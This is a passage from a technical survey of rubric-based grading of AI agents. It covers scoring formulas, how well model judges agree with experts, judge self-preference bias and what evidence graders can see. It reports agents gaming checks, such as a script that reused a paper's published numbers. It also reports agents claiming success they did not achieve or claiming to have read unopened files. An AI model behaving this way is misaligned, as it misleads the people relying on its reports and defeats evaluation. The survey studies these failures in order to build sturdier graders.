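Rubric writers have to trade coverage against specificity. Judges mark specific criteria more reliably, but those criteria cover only what the writer thought of. Broad criteria can cover the rest, including hard-to-define qualities such as whether a treatment is appropriate, but how well they do so depends on the judge's knowledge of the subject. A sensible rubric usually has both. Zheng and colleagues, for example, combine broad criteria on ethics and safety with specific ones on particular drugs and laboratory values.

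### Groups and gates

Another remedy keeps the criteria and changes the formula. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, criteria that belong together form a group, and the group earns its points only if all of them hold:

score = (weight of the groups in which every criterion holds) ÷ (weight of all groups)

Within a group, a penalty becomes a condition that the work must avoid the fault, and its points count towards the group's weight. For the bus report, the planner might group the cost figure with the absence of invented sources (10 + 8 = 18 points), group the charging schemes with winter range (7 + 5 = 12), and leave the summary by itself (3). The original report earns only the first group, so it scores 18 of 33 points, or 55%. In the table, "everything" means all four positive criteria, and only the last report cites an invented source.

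| What the report contains | Points rule | Grouped rule |
|---|---|---|
| Cost figure and charging schemes (the original) | 68% | 55% |
| The same, plus the false claim about the depot | 68% | 55% |
| Cost figure only | 40% | 55% |
| Cost figure and summary | 52% | 64% |
| Everything except the cost figure | 60% | 45% |
| Everything, plus an invented source | 68% | 45% |

The report with the right cost and a summary now scores higher than the one with everything except the cost. An invented source also lowers the score more, because it cancels the credit for the cost figure. But the original report gets no credit for comparing charging schemes, because it omits winter range, and it scores no better than a report with only a cost figure. It scores lower than the report with a cost figure and a summary, though many planners would find it more useful. The false claim about the depot still doesn't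 lower the score.

Grouping rubric items changes how much each one adds to the score. Under the points rule, comparing charging schemes always adds 7/25, or 28 percentage points. Under the grouped rule, it adds 12/33, or 36 points, if the report also covers winter range, and nothing otherwise. An agent that covers winter range in one attempt out of five therefore gains about 7 points on average from the comparison. Under this rule, the agent gains more by completing one group than by doing the easy items in several.

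The edited clinical answers show the same shift. With the original criteria grouped, naming an item without analysing it lowered the reward by 0.3 points instead of raising it by 7.3. A needless test lowered it by 1.4 points, or by 5.8 when each group also had a "failure clause", a sentence describing something that voids the whole group, such as delaying urgent care. Someone still has to think of each failure clause in advance, and the group scores are still added together, so an agent can make up for one failed group with another. The all-or-nothing condition may be stricter than necessary, since partial credit within each group did about as well in training.

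A gate, such as the blockers in FrontierPhysics, goes further and makes the whole score depend on a few conditions. In one manufacturing task in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), the agent gets credit for the shape of the part only if the cutting tool's path is free of collisions. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the reward for content to zero if an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. Gates keep points earned elsewhere from making up for the faults they cover, but the designers have to know which faults are fatal.

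A minimum total is easier to set but less effective. Zheng and colleagues worried that average scores reward answers for meeting a few scattered criteria, so they also calculate a score that gives no credit to an answer meeting fewer than 10 of its 30 criteria. This lowered the models' results by about 20 percentage points, to between 17.8% and 32.9%. However, any ten criteria satisfy the threshold, so an answer can pass without including a crucial safety warning. *EverydayBench* (2026) partly avoids this problem by requiring a minimum score on every component as well as 85% overall.

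The strictest rule requires every criterion to hold, as in APEX-Agents and *ShellBench* (2026), so meeting some criteria can't make up for missing another. Every report in the table above would fail under this rule. It also becomes much harder to pass as criteria are added. If an agent has a 99% chance of meeting each criterion, independently of the others, it passes a four-item rubric 96% of the time and a hundred-item rubric only 37% of the time.

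This strictness can change which model ranks higher. In tests by Panavas and colleagues, GPT-5.5 passed 21.5% of attempts and Claude Opus 4.8, at its default setting, passed 18.9%. When they allowed one failed criterion per attempt, Opus rose to about 41% and GPT-5.5 to about 32%. Programs did all the marking, so the reversal comes entirely from the change in the pass rule. Which ranking is more useful depends on what the agents missed. The researchers report that agents often missed a control, such as a required approval, which may matter more to a company than everything the agent got right.

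Partial credit is still useful, especially for seeing whether weak agents are improving. In *iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark of phone tasks, the best agents met most of the criteria even on tasks they failed. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) treats a criterion that bundles several requirements as defective, because bundling prevents consistent partial credit. Developers can keep the detail by having the judge mark each criterion separately and grouping the marks afterwards. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the judge instead gives one verdict per group, so the marks don't show which criterion failed.

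### What longer lists can cure

Some benchmarks, such as PaperBench, try to cover more of the agent's work by using many criteria. This helps with some problems. Each fact added to the list is another that the agent loses points for getting wrong. A long list also distinguishes between reports that a five-item rubric would score the same, and a single mistake by the judge usually matters less.

But longer lists make compensation worse unless the weights change too. If the planner adds 50 one-point criteria to the bus rubric, an answer that omits the cost figure loses 10/75 of the score, or 13%, instead of 40%. To restore the 40% penalty, the planner would have to raise the cost figure's weight from 10 points to about 43. A tree can keep the penalty at 40% by giving the cost its own heavily weighted branch, however many small items the other branches contain.

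Changing the weights may make little difference on ordinary answers. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) varied the weights and hierarchy while keeping the criteria and marks fixed. It found no consistent improvement and concluded that the choice of criteria matters more. This is plausible when good answers tend to do well on most criteria, because almost any weighting then gives a similar ranking. Weights matter more when an agent covers all the easy items and misses the important one, as in the bus example.

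Adding criteria also does little to catch unlisted errors unless the new criteria happen to cover the facts that are wrong. Farrow and colleagues found that adding irrelevant criteria did not make rubrics better at separating sound answers from faulty ones. The planner could add 50 items about ticket prices, driver training and noise, and the false claim about the depot would still not lower the score.

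## How often language-model judges agree with experts

The last section assumed that the judge marks every criterion correctly. Researchers test this by having people mark the same criteria and comparing their marks with the judge's. The agreement they report ranges from near-perfect to mediocre, partly because studies measure it in different ways.

### Four measures of agreement

Suppose experts check 100 criteria for a batch of bus reports and find 80 met and 20 not met. The table compares two invented model judges with a third judge that marks every criterion as met without reading the reports.

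| | Lenient judge | Strict judge | Always "met" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct marks on the 80 met criteria | 76 | 66 | 80 |
| Correct marks on the 20 unmet criteria | 8 | 18 | 0 |
| Raw agreement | 84% | 84% | 80% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0 |
| Macro F1 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Balanced accuracy | 67.5% | 86.3% | 50% |

*Raw agreement* is the share of a judge's marks that match the experts' marks. It makes a judge look better than it is when most criteria are met, because marking a criterion "met" is then usually right. The lenient judge misses 12 of the 20 failures but still agrees with the experts 84% of the time.

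*Cohen's kappa* corrects for agreement by chance. The experts mark 80% of the criteria as met and the lenient judge marks 88%. If the two sets of marks had nothing to do with each other, they would still match in 0.80 × 0.88 + 0.20 × 0.12 = 72.8% of cases. Kappa is the agreement beyond that level, divided by the most there could be:

kappa = (0.84 − 0.728) ÷ (1 − 0.728) = 0.41

*F1* scores one kind of mark at a time. For "not met", it is twice the number of correct "not met" marks, divided by that doubled count plus all the judge's errors. The lenient judge gets 16 ÷ (16 + 16) = 0.50 for "not met" and 152 ÷ (152 + 16) = 0.90 for "met". *Macro F1* is the average of the two, 0.70. It weights both outcomes equally even if one is rare, as Zheng and colleagues explain.

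*Balanced accuracy* averages the judge's success rates on met and unmet criteria. For the lenient judge, these are 95% and 40%, which gives 67.5%.

When Rao and Callison-Burch had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash mark the same research reports, the two judges agreed on 78.5% of the marks, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.53. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 54% agreement.

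### Tests on agents' work

Starace and colleagues ran an early test for PaperBench in 2025. They hand-graded partial replications of five machine-learning papers against the rubrics. Some replications were written from scratch and others were adapted from the original authors' code. They then compared the grades of five OpenAI models with these human marks, which they called JudgeEval. Random marking had an F1 of 0.49, GPT-4o-mini 0.59, GPT-4o 0.73 and o1-mini 0.78. The best judge, o1, reached 0.84 at a cost of $830 per paper, while o3-mini reached 0.83 for $66 and became PaperBench's judge.

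Starace and colleagues considered o3-mini a reasonable stand-in for a human grader, though less accurate than an expert. JudgeEval contained no submissions designed to fool the judge, so it tests how judges handle honest attempts. All five models are now far out of date, and the result is useful mainly for interpreting PaperBench's 2025 scores.

RuVerBench, from June 2026, is larger and uses stronger judges. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* describes the benchmark's 2,458 pairs of a criterion and a piece of agent work, of which 1,615 involve research reports and 843 involve coding trajectories. The trajectories average 49,400 tokens (words or pieces of words), about seven times the average for the reports. Hired annotators and an internal team separately marked every pair and agreed on 90.4% of them, with a kappa of 0.81. The researchers then rechecked each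 disagreement to settle the final mark.

On the coding trajectories, 698 of the 843 criteria are met, so a judge that marked every criterion as met would have 83% raw agreement. The researchers therefore used balanced accuracy, averaged over four categories of criteria. The table shows results for some of the 18 models they tested.

| Judge | Research reports | Coding trajectories |
|---|---|---|
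| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2 | 84.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6 | 61.7 |
| Human reference | 94.5 | 90.5 |

The best model, GPT-5.4, roughly matches the human reference on reports and comes within about a point of it on trajectories. The reference is an average of two groups. On trajectories, the hired annotators scored 94.8 and the internal team 86.2, so GPT-5.4 beat the internal team but fell well short of the hired annotators. The comparison also slightly favours the humans, because any mark both groups agreed on became the official answer. If they made the same mistake, it counts as correct, and a model that avoided it loses credit.

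Judges did worst on criteria that require connecting several pieces of evidence. On reports, criteria about reasoning and facts were generally harder than those about format or numbers. GPT-5.4, for example, scored 95.1 on format and 86.4 on logic. On trajectories, the hardest categories across all models were tool use and compliance with project rules. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 86.0 on whether the agent had done the requested task but only 72.1 on tool use. The tool use category has only about 90 criteria, so small differences there mean little.

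The researchers read through the strongest models' mistakes and found two main types. In the first, the judge accepts partial evidence. For example, one criterion required a table row to include a study's title and two other details. Qwen3.5-27B passed a row that lacked them because the row contained related information about the study. In the second, the judge adds a requirement of its own. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 failed a report that described a filter for copied code because the report did not explicitly call the filter a necessary safeguard.

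The strongest models, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, also made different mistakes. Compared in pairs, their errors overlapped by an average of only 16% on reports and 21% on trajectories. GPT-5.4 tended to be too strict with trajectories and too lenient with reports, while Claude Opus 4.7 did the opposite. A judge's leniency on one kind of work therefore doesn't reliably predict its leniency on another.

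### Batching and voting

Judging one criterion per call means that a rubric with 100 criteria requires 100 calls. Putting several criteria into one call saves money, and on RuVerBench's research reports it raised or lowered accuracy only modestly. On trajectories, however, all six models tested lost accuracy with four or five criteria per call, often by more than ten points, and GLM-5.1 lost 35 points with five. The experiment used a fifth of the benchmark and probably included only about 30 unmet coding criteria, so the exact losses are uncertain, but losses this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

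Another option is to ask the same judge several times and take the majority mark. This brought gains of up to about four points on trajectories and about one point on reports, mostly from the first three to five votes. Voting helps only where the judge is usually right. A majority of three is correct 90% of the time if each vote has an 80% chance of being correct, but only 35% of the time if each vote has a 40% chance.

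Adding votes can lower a judge's score. GPT-OSS-120B scored 3.6 points lower overall with nine votes than with one. On about a fifth of the coding criteria, it was wrong more often than right, and going from one vote to nine lowered its accuracy on those criteria from 10.5% to zero.

Changing the instructions had mixed effects too. Telling the judge to pass a criterion only if the work explicitly and completely satisfies it improved Qwen3.5-27B's score on trajectories by 11.8 points but worsened Kimi K2.6's by 9.2.

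RuVerBench probably makes judging look easier than it usually is. The researchers removed criteria that were ambiguous, depended on personal preference or missing information, or combined several independent conditions. For example, they dropped a criterion that required the "most up-to-date" information because no date was specified. About 6% of the source criteria were ambiguous or unverifiable, even though people had already checked the rubrics. Rubrics written quickly for a new task may contain many more such criteria. The test also leaves out spreadsheets and slide decks. BankerVerifierBench, discussed in the next section, covers both.

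### When the experts disagree

Medical criteria leave more room for judgement. HealthBench came with a large set of physicians' marks for checking its judge, GPT-4.1. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1 had a macro F1 of 0.709. In the same check, agreement between GPT-4.1 and physicians ranged from 55% to 75%, the same range as agreement between physicians. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the test on a sample of 3,000 cases and found a macro F1 of 0.707.

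The check covers only 34 of HealthBench's more than 48,000 criteria. These 34 are general and apply to many conversations, such as whether the answer refers an emergency to urgent care. Most of the others are specific to one conversation. GPT-4.1 may mark those more accurately, but this check didn't test them.

Physicians often disagreed on the 34 criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 marks by 186 physicians and found that physicians marking the same answer on the same criterion disagreed in 22.5% of cases. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar level of disagreement on a Japanese adaptation of the benchmark, where two physicians agreed on 75.6% of 911 marks, with a kappa of 0.51.

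Unusual graders and badly worded criteria explain little of the disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the marks of seven physicians with unusual grading habits, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points. Differences between criteria explained 4% to 7% of the variation in disagreement, and no two medical specialties differed significantly.

Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously phrased, compared with 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. The rate was almost as low, 13.4%, where the conversation was clear but the medicine itself was uncertain. Better-written test conversations might therefore reduce disagreement, though missing or unclear information explains only about 3% of the variation.

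Borgohain and Mariathas also attribute 81.8% of the variation in the marks to the individual case and conclude that much of the disagreement is built into the task. The figure is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because their statistical model accounts for the physician and the criterion but not for the answer. The 81.8% therefore includes variation that arises because some answers meet a criterion and others don't, and it would be large even if physicians never disagreed.

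Some of the disagreement may also come from physicians who would mark the same case differently a second time. No physician in the data marked a case twice, so nobody can measure this for HealthBench. In a pathology study that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists who saw the same breast biopsy twice repeated a borderline diagnosis only 53% of the time.

### What "as good as a human" means

If a model agrees with physicians as often as they agree with one another, whether it grades as well as a physician depends on why the physicians disagree.

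Suppose that every criterion has a correct mark and that physicians make independent mistakes at the same rate. Two physicians who are each right 87% of the time would both be right in 75.7% of cases (0.87 × 0.87) and both wrong in 1.7%, so they would agree about 77% of the time, close to the rate in HealthBench. A perfect judge would agree with each of them only 87% of the time. A good judge can therefore show only moderate agreement with one physician, and averaging several physicians' marks would give a better standard.

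But physicians may also disagree because they tolerate different levels of risk or expect different things from a good answer. In that case there may be no correct mark, and a judge can only follow one standard or another. Asking more physicians would then show how opinion is divided, which a single met-or-not-met mark hides.

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) tries to make the comparison fair by testing physicians in the same way as the model judge. Three senior physicians independently marked the criteria for 159 answers. The study compared each physician with the other two, and a fourth physician settled disagreements between those two. The model judge passed if its macro F1 was at least the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if its 95% confidence interval included their average.

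This is more informative than an agreement figure alone, but the standard is easy to meet. With three physicians, the lower quartile lies between the weakest and the middle one. The second condition is also easier to meet with less data, because a smaller sample widens the confidence interval.

When many physicians share the grading, strict and lenient graders partly offset each other. A single model usually grades everything, so even if it matches a typical physician, its biases affect every score.

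The "human" graders in a comparison may not be experts. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organization RAND, compared automatic graders with experts' numerical scores on four kinds of text. For two of the four, the study also recruited three non-experts each: administrative assistants for school essays, and research assistants with at most introductory college biology for specialist biology answers. On the essays, GPT-4.1's average error was about 3 percentage points smaller than the non-experts' 16%. On the biology answers, its advantage was not significant in the most cautious analysis. GPT-4.1 cost less than a thousandth as much, which makes it a good substitute for untrained graders, but the study didn't test whether it could replace experts.

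The RAND study also casts some doubt on splitting a judgement into small criteria. Giving the model the whole scoring guide in one prompt usually worked better than splitting it into weighted sub-criteria. On a test of harmful answers, GPT-4.1's average error was 9.8% with the single prompt and 23.5% with the sub-criteria. However, another model had written those sub-criteria from a general scoring guide, and an algorithm had set their weights using artificial examples.

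The biology answers are closer to ordinary rubric grading, because experts had already listed what each answer should contain. Marking those items one at a time cut Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 26.3% to 15.5%. GPT-4.1's error was slightly lower when it marked the whole list at once (12.0% against 14.4%), but that difference is small enough to be chance. All the models in the study are old, so the main lesson is to test both methods on current judges.

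### How judge errors change the score

Agreement figures matter because a judge's errors change scores. For a rubric with equal weights and no negative points, let *s* be the true score, the share of criteria that the work meets. Let *a* be the false-pass rate, the share of unmet criteria that the judge marks as met, and let *b* be the false-fail rate, the share of met criteria that the judge marks as unmet.

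The judge correctly passes a share 1 − b of the met criteria and wrongly passes a share a of the rest. The expected score is therefore

expected score = s(1 − b) + (1 − s)a = a + s(1 − a − b).

If two systems have different true scores, *a* raises both equally, and the gap between them is multiplied by 1 − a − b. Suppose one system truly meets 50% of the criteria and another 70%. The lenient judge from the first table has a = 12/20 = 0.60 and b = 4/80 = 0.05, so it scores them at 77.5% and 84.5%, and the 20-point gap shrinks to 7. The strict judge has a = 0.10 and b = 0.175, so it scores them at about 46% and 61%, a gap of 14.5 points. The strict judge therefore preserves about twice as much of the difference, even though both judges have the same raw agreement.

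The factor also follows directly from balanced accuracy. If B is balanced accuracy as a fraction, then 1 − a − b = 2B − 1. RuVerBench's best results, 94.7 and 89.4, correspond to factors of about 0.89 and 0.79. A true gap of 10 points would shrink to roughly 9 on reports and 8 on trajectories. (This is approximate, because RuVerBench averages over categories.)

Grading errors raise low scores and lower high ones. With false-pass and false-fail rates of 10% each, a true score of 20% becomes 26%, and a true score of 90% becomes 82%. On a hard benchmark where most criteria are unmet, false passes can make up a noticeable part of the score. Anyone who has measured both error rates on similar work can estimate the true score as (reported score − a) ÷ (1 − a − b), where a is the false-pass rate and b is the false-fail rate.

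Under all-or-nothing scoring, a judge's errors compound just as an agent's do. If a judge has an independent 5% chance of wrongly failing each criterion that the work meets, flawless work passes a twenty-item rubric only 36% of the time.

The formula gives an average, and individual scores vary around it. If the judge gets each mark wrong 10% of the time at random, the typical random error in a score is 30 percentage points divided by the square root of the number of criteria. That is 21 points with two criteria, 3 points with 100, and 0.3 points over 100 tasks with 100 criteria each. Adding criteria removes most of the random error but doesn't change *a* or *b*, so a systematically lenient judge will still give scores that are too high on average.

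Rao and Callison-Burch's comparison shows how large systematic differences can be. Each of their two judges marked three research systems on the same 931 criteria:

| System | Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | Gemini 3 Flash as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 69.2% | 81.0% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 62.0% | 77.1% |
| Grok 3 DeepSearch | 57.9% | 61.8% |

Both judges rank the systems in the same order, but OpenAI's system leads Grok's by 4 points with one judge and 15 with the other. The gap between the top two is statistically significant only with Claude as judge. Gemini 3 Flash was more lenient overall, but it raised Grok's score much less than the others. The error rates of at least one judge must depend on which system wrote the report, and when they do, errors can change the order of the systems as well as narrow the gaps between their scores.

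### Whether judges favour their own family

A model may grade its own work, or that of related models, too generously. Judges are often among the models being tested, as in HealthBench and APEX-Agents.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, first tested for this bias on tasks where software can determine the correct grade. They had 12 models judge whether programs, including ones they had written themselves, would pass particular tests. For each judge, they divided the rate at which it wrongly passed its own programs by the rate at which it wrongly passed programs from unrelated model families, so a ratio of 1 means no bias.

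Eight of the 12 judges had ratios clearly above 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a ratio of 1.8 and GPT-5 had a ratio of 20, although GPT-5 marked 97% of all tests correctly. Stronger models tend to make subtler mistakes, which might explain the result. But when Pombal and colleagues compared only programs of similar difficulty, GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of four groups. On simpler instructions, such as writing without commas, most ratios were only slightly above 1, and just two were statistically significant.

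These ratios could arise even if the model doesn't recognize or prefer its own work, because a model that overlooked a bug while writing a program may overlook it again while grading. Either way, models from the judge's own family get more false passes when systems are compared.

Pombal and colleagues used HealthBench to measure the effect on actual scores. They took the majority mark of five models from different families as the standard and subtracted each judge's general leniency. GPT-5 gave itself almost 5 extra points out of 100, Gemma 3 4B about 11, Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 1.5, and Llama 4 Maverick none. Because the standard is based on other models' marks, some of GPT-5's extra points could come from cases where it was right and the majority was wrong. Still, 5 points is enough to change the ranking of closely matched systems.

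The bias was stronger on criteria that subtract points than on those that add them, and stronger on topics such as communication and emergency referrals than on accuracy. Precise wording may help, but the programming results show that even completely objective criteria don't eliminate the bias.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) also found that when models ranked medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and seven of the eight still did so without a rubric. The judges favoured other models from their own family by about the same amount. Hiding the models' names does not fix this bias, which was slightly larger when the names were hidden.

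Using several judges helps more. In Pombal and colleagues' instruction-following test, a majority vote of five models from different families reduced the bias but did not eliminate it, and the vote was at least as accurate as the individual models. A judge from a family outside the comparison would avoid this bias, but finding one is difficult when a benchmark covers all the leading developers.

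## What the grader gets to see of an agent's work

The bus rubric subtracts 8 points if the report cites a source that does not exist. A judge that sees only the report cannot look the source up, so it has to guess from whether the citation sounds familiar. Agents also leave evidence outside the deliverable, including the trajectory, other files in their workspace and the records of any service they used. Benchmarks differ in how much of this evidence they show the judge.

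### How PaperBench selects the evidence

PaperBench's judge grades one criterion at a time. Its prompt contains the paper, the whole rubric, the criterion and the agent's submission. Since the submission is often too long for the prompt, the judge ranks the files by relevance and reads only the top ten. If the necessary code is in a lower-ranked file, the judge may fail a correct implementation.

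The type of criterion also determines what the judge can read:

| Evidence | Code criteria | Execution criteria | Result criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | yes | yes | yes |
| Source code | yes | yes | no |
| The script that runs everything | yes | yes | yes |
| Log of the rerun | no | yes | yes |
| Files the rerun created or changed | no | no | yes |

The last row covers only files from the rerun on a fresh machine, so it excludes any results the agent typed in by hand. A submission without the main script gets zero on every execution and result criterion, however good its code is.

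A rerun shows that a script produced the numbers, but not how. *Automated Table Reproduction via Code Generation* (2026) describes an agent that found a paper's results among the supplied files and wrote a script that reused them. Such a script runs without errors and its output matches the paper, so the study added a second model judge that reads the script to check how it gets its numbers. PaperBench's agents also have the paper, so they could write a program that prints its numbers into a new file. PaperBench's judge could see this in the source code, but it isn't given the source code when it grades result criteria.

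### Reading code without running it

Starace and colleagues also released a cheaper version, PaperBench Code-Dev, in which the agent only has to write the code and the judge marks only the code criteria. This version skips the rerun, and grading costs about $10 per paper instead of $66. With the same agent software, o1 scored 43.4% on Code-Dev and 24.4% on the full benchmark.

Some of that gap reflects difficulty, since writing code for an experiment is easier than getting it to run and match the paper. But the Code-Dev score also doesn't predict the full score well. The correlation between o1's scores on the two versions is only 0.48, so one accounts for less than a quarter of the variation in the other. Starace and colleagues recommend Code-Dev only as a noisy first indication, because in practice nobody can fully verify that code is correct without running it.

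Other fields have the same problem. *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?* (2026) let Claude Opus 4.6 read papers and their files but not run anything. The model understood the papers well but often missed details needed for the computation, such as unstated settings and data preparation steps. For web pages, the Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) recommends a judge that operates the finished page in a live browser. This judge was harder for models to exploit during training than one that inspects the source code.

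### Four views of the same banking work

In November 2026, Dücker and colleagues compared four graders on the same work. Their dataset, BankerVerifierBench, covers 24 randomly chosen BankerToolBench tasks with 2,464 criteria. Agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro or GLM-5 did each task once. Two investment bankers opened the files and independently marked every criterion. They agreed on 92.1% of the marks, with a kappa of 0.82, and a senior reviewer settled the disagreements. The agents' work met 66.3% of the criteria.

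The grader Autorubric reads the agent's trajectory but never opens the files. Archipelago, the grader from APEX-Agents, compares the file system before and after the agent's work and reads text extracted from the documents that changed. Agent-as-a-Judge opens files itself but follows a fixed workflow. Gandalf, which Dücker and colleagues built, runs inside the agent's environment on a copy of its files. For each criterion, it decides which files to open and what code to run.

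The table shows the results with Gemini 3 Flash as the underlying model. The second dataset, OpenClaw, has 396 criteria across 24 personal-assistant tasks, such as arranging appointments and contacting people.

| Grader | Evidence | Wrong marks, banking | Wrong marks, OpenClaw | Cost of grading the banking tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autorubric | trajectory | 11.1% | 7.6% | $80.92 |
| Archipelago | extracted text | 10.3% | 21.8% | $46.73 |
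| Agent-as-a-Judge | files, fixed workflow | 18.5% | 19.8% | $53.25 |
| Gandalf | files and tools, free choice | 9.2% | 5.3% | $9.81 |

The study's main measure is F1 for "not met". On the banking tasks, Gandalf scored 0.864 and Archipelago 0.852, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Gandalf's clear advantage was its cost, about a fifth of Archipelago's. It marks half a rubric in one session and can reuse what it has read, whereas Archipelago and Autorubric make a separate call for every criterion. Producing the work cost $14.36, and grading it with Autorubric cost more than five times as much.

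Switching the underlying model from Gemini 3 Flash to GPT-5.4 raised Gandalf's F1 to 0.892 but lowered Archipelago's to 0.765, because Archipelago made about 238 more false fails. GPT-5.4 may be quicker to fail a criterion when the extracted text lacks the evidence.

On OpenClaw, Gandalf scored 0.955, Autorubric 0.934 and Archipelago 0.842. Archipelago wrongly failed about 80 of the 160 criteria that the agents had met, compared with 6 for Gandalf. Many of these criteria depend on whether the agent sent a message or created an event, which may not change any document that Archipelago can read. The trajectory does record the tool call, which probably explains why Autorubric did well without opening any files.

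### Which checks fail under which view

Dücker and colleagues also sorted the criteria by the kind of check each one requires. The table shows the percentage of wrong marks on the banking tasks for five of the nine kinds.

| Check | Trajectory | Extracted text | Fixed workflow | Free choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stated value is correct | 5.9 | 5.3 | 11.8 | 4.8 |
| A calculated figure is correct | 11.8 | 9.0 | 19.3 | 7.0 |
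| The accounting follows conventions | 16.2 | 13.0 | 23.9 | 10.9 |
| The presentation looks right | 17.0 | 16.2 | 25.0 | 16.1 |
| Values match across sheets or files | 14.1 | 14.5 | 28.8 | 15.4 |

Spreadsheets show why the file format matters. A cell can hold a formula or a typed-in number, and both may look the same in extracted text or a screenshot. But if someone changes an assumption, only the formula updates. Extraction can also lose layout settings and references between files. The agent's trajectory may preserve some of this information, for example in the code that built the spreadsheet, but it does not show the finished sheet.

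Opening the files did not help with every check. Matching values across sheets and files was hard for all four graders, and Gandalf was slightly worse at it than Autorubric and Archipelago. Gandalf was also no better than Archipelago at judging presentation.

Gandalf's developers ran this comparison and chose the other three graders, and they have not released the OpenClaw data. Only Gandalf got a guide to banking conventions, although removing it made no measurable difference to F1. The graders also differ in their prompts and in how they group criteria, so the results do not isolate the effect of the evidence.

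Results from RewardKit, a grader that another team developed at about the same time, further support the general approach. RewardKit also opens files freely in the agent's environment. Its F1 was statistically indistinguishable from Gandalf's with three of four underlying models and 0.012 lower with the fourth, and it cost 24% to 44% less. Also giving RewardKit the trajectory, the task instructions and extra data tools barely changed its F1, which was 0.884 with these additions and 0.885 without them. For these banking criteria, the files seem to contain nearly all the evidence a judge needs.

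Graders of computer-use agents, which operate ordinary software through its screen, face a similar choice. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared two kinds of grader using the same checklists. A model judge that read the agent's actions and screenshots agreed with humans on 95 of 120 tasks, while programs that read the application's state agreed on 113. The graders differed in more than the evidence they saw, but some of the model judge's failures clearly came from what the screenshots left out. For instance, the decisive line in a terminal may have scrolled off the screen. *StructAgent* (2026) shows that state checks can also fail, with cases where a check used the wrong signal or missed a confirmation that was visible on the screen.

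### Judges that believe the agent

Agents usually end their trajectory with a message about what they have done, and judges tend to trust it. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations in which a program checked the final state of the system. Of the 1,730 failures, 36% were false successes, in which the agent reported success anyway, for instance by announcing a refund that was not in the database.

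Advani then had five models read a sample of these conversations and judge whether the agent had completed the task. The study measured how often a judge would rate a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would give 50%. The best score was 64%, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the agent's closing message removed. With the message included, Sonnet scored 58%. Giving it the full task specification did not raise its score above 64%.

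Three of the judges also gave higher completion scores to failures that ended confidently than to failures the agent admitted, by 0.27 to 0.36 on a 0-to-1 scale. A simple word-frequency classifier reached about 83% on tasks it had not seen, so the conversations contained usable clues. The judges in this study date from 2024 and 2025, and current models may make this mistake less often.

A judge may fail to use the extra evidence it is given. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with simulated services, such as email and scheduling, that log every request independently of the agent's account. The researchers gave a judge running on Gemini 3 Flash the full transcript and the code of the benchmark's own grader. The judge missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that the benchmark's programmed checks had found. When the researchers added the service logs, it missed the same 12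 and raised two false alarms. The sample is small, but the result suggests that a program should check any rule precise enough to program, such as a ban on emailing certain people.

Another remedy is to limit how much the grader relies on the agent's own claims. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "attested" evidence, such as a file the grader has read or a screenshot taken after an action, from "asserted" evidence, such as the agent's closing message. The grader can use an assertion to decide where to look, but cannot accept it alone as proof that the agent met a requirement. In three computer-use environments, this grader accepted 5% to 14% of failed attempts, compared with 15% to 28% for a judge that read a fixed set of observations. The grader also rejected about 80% of false reports of completion. Part of the improvement comes from the grader declining to decide on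 18% to 30% of attempts, which the study counted as failures.

### What remains invisible with full file access

A grader that can open every file in the workspace cannot see an email the agent sent or a calendar entry it deleted. For that, it needs access to the service itself, as Gandalf had on OpenClaw, or to logs like those in Claw-Eval. Benchmark designers can provide either when they build the services, but this is harder when an agent acts on a real company's systems.

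The grader may also not check the original sources. If an agent downloads the wrong company filing but copies its figures correctly, every number in the spreadsheet will match the file in the workspace. Dücker and colleagues gave Gandalf tools for looking up market data and filings, but found no measurable gain in F1. They suggest this is because the agents' downloads were already in the workspace, and because many criteria state the expected value, so the judge doesn't need the source. Sources may still matter for criteria that don't state a value, such as "every citation supports its claim."

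Claims that something does not exist are especially hard to check from the agent's records. The grader in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) fails an agent that states a price found in none of its screenshots. But it accepts an agent's report that a clinic has no online booking if no screenshot shows a booking page and there is no well-known one, even though the agent may not have visited the right page.

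Files also do not show which steps the agent took, because a file the agent read looks the same as one it never opened. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including Claude Fable 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, on reviewing sets of documents or code. The study counted a file as read if even one line unique to it reached the model. By this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 reviews. In 80.4% of those reviews, the agent either claimed to have read everything or did not mention the unread files.

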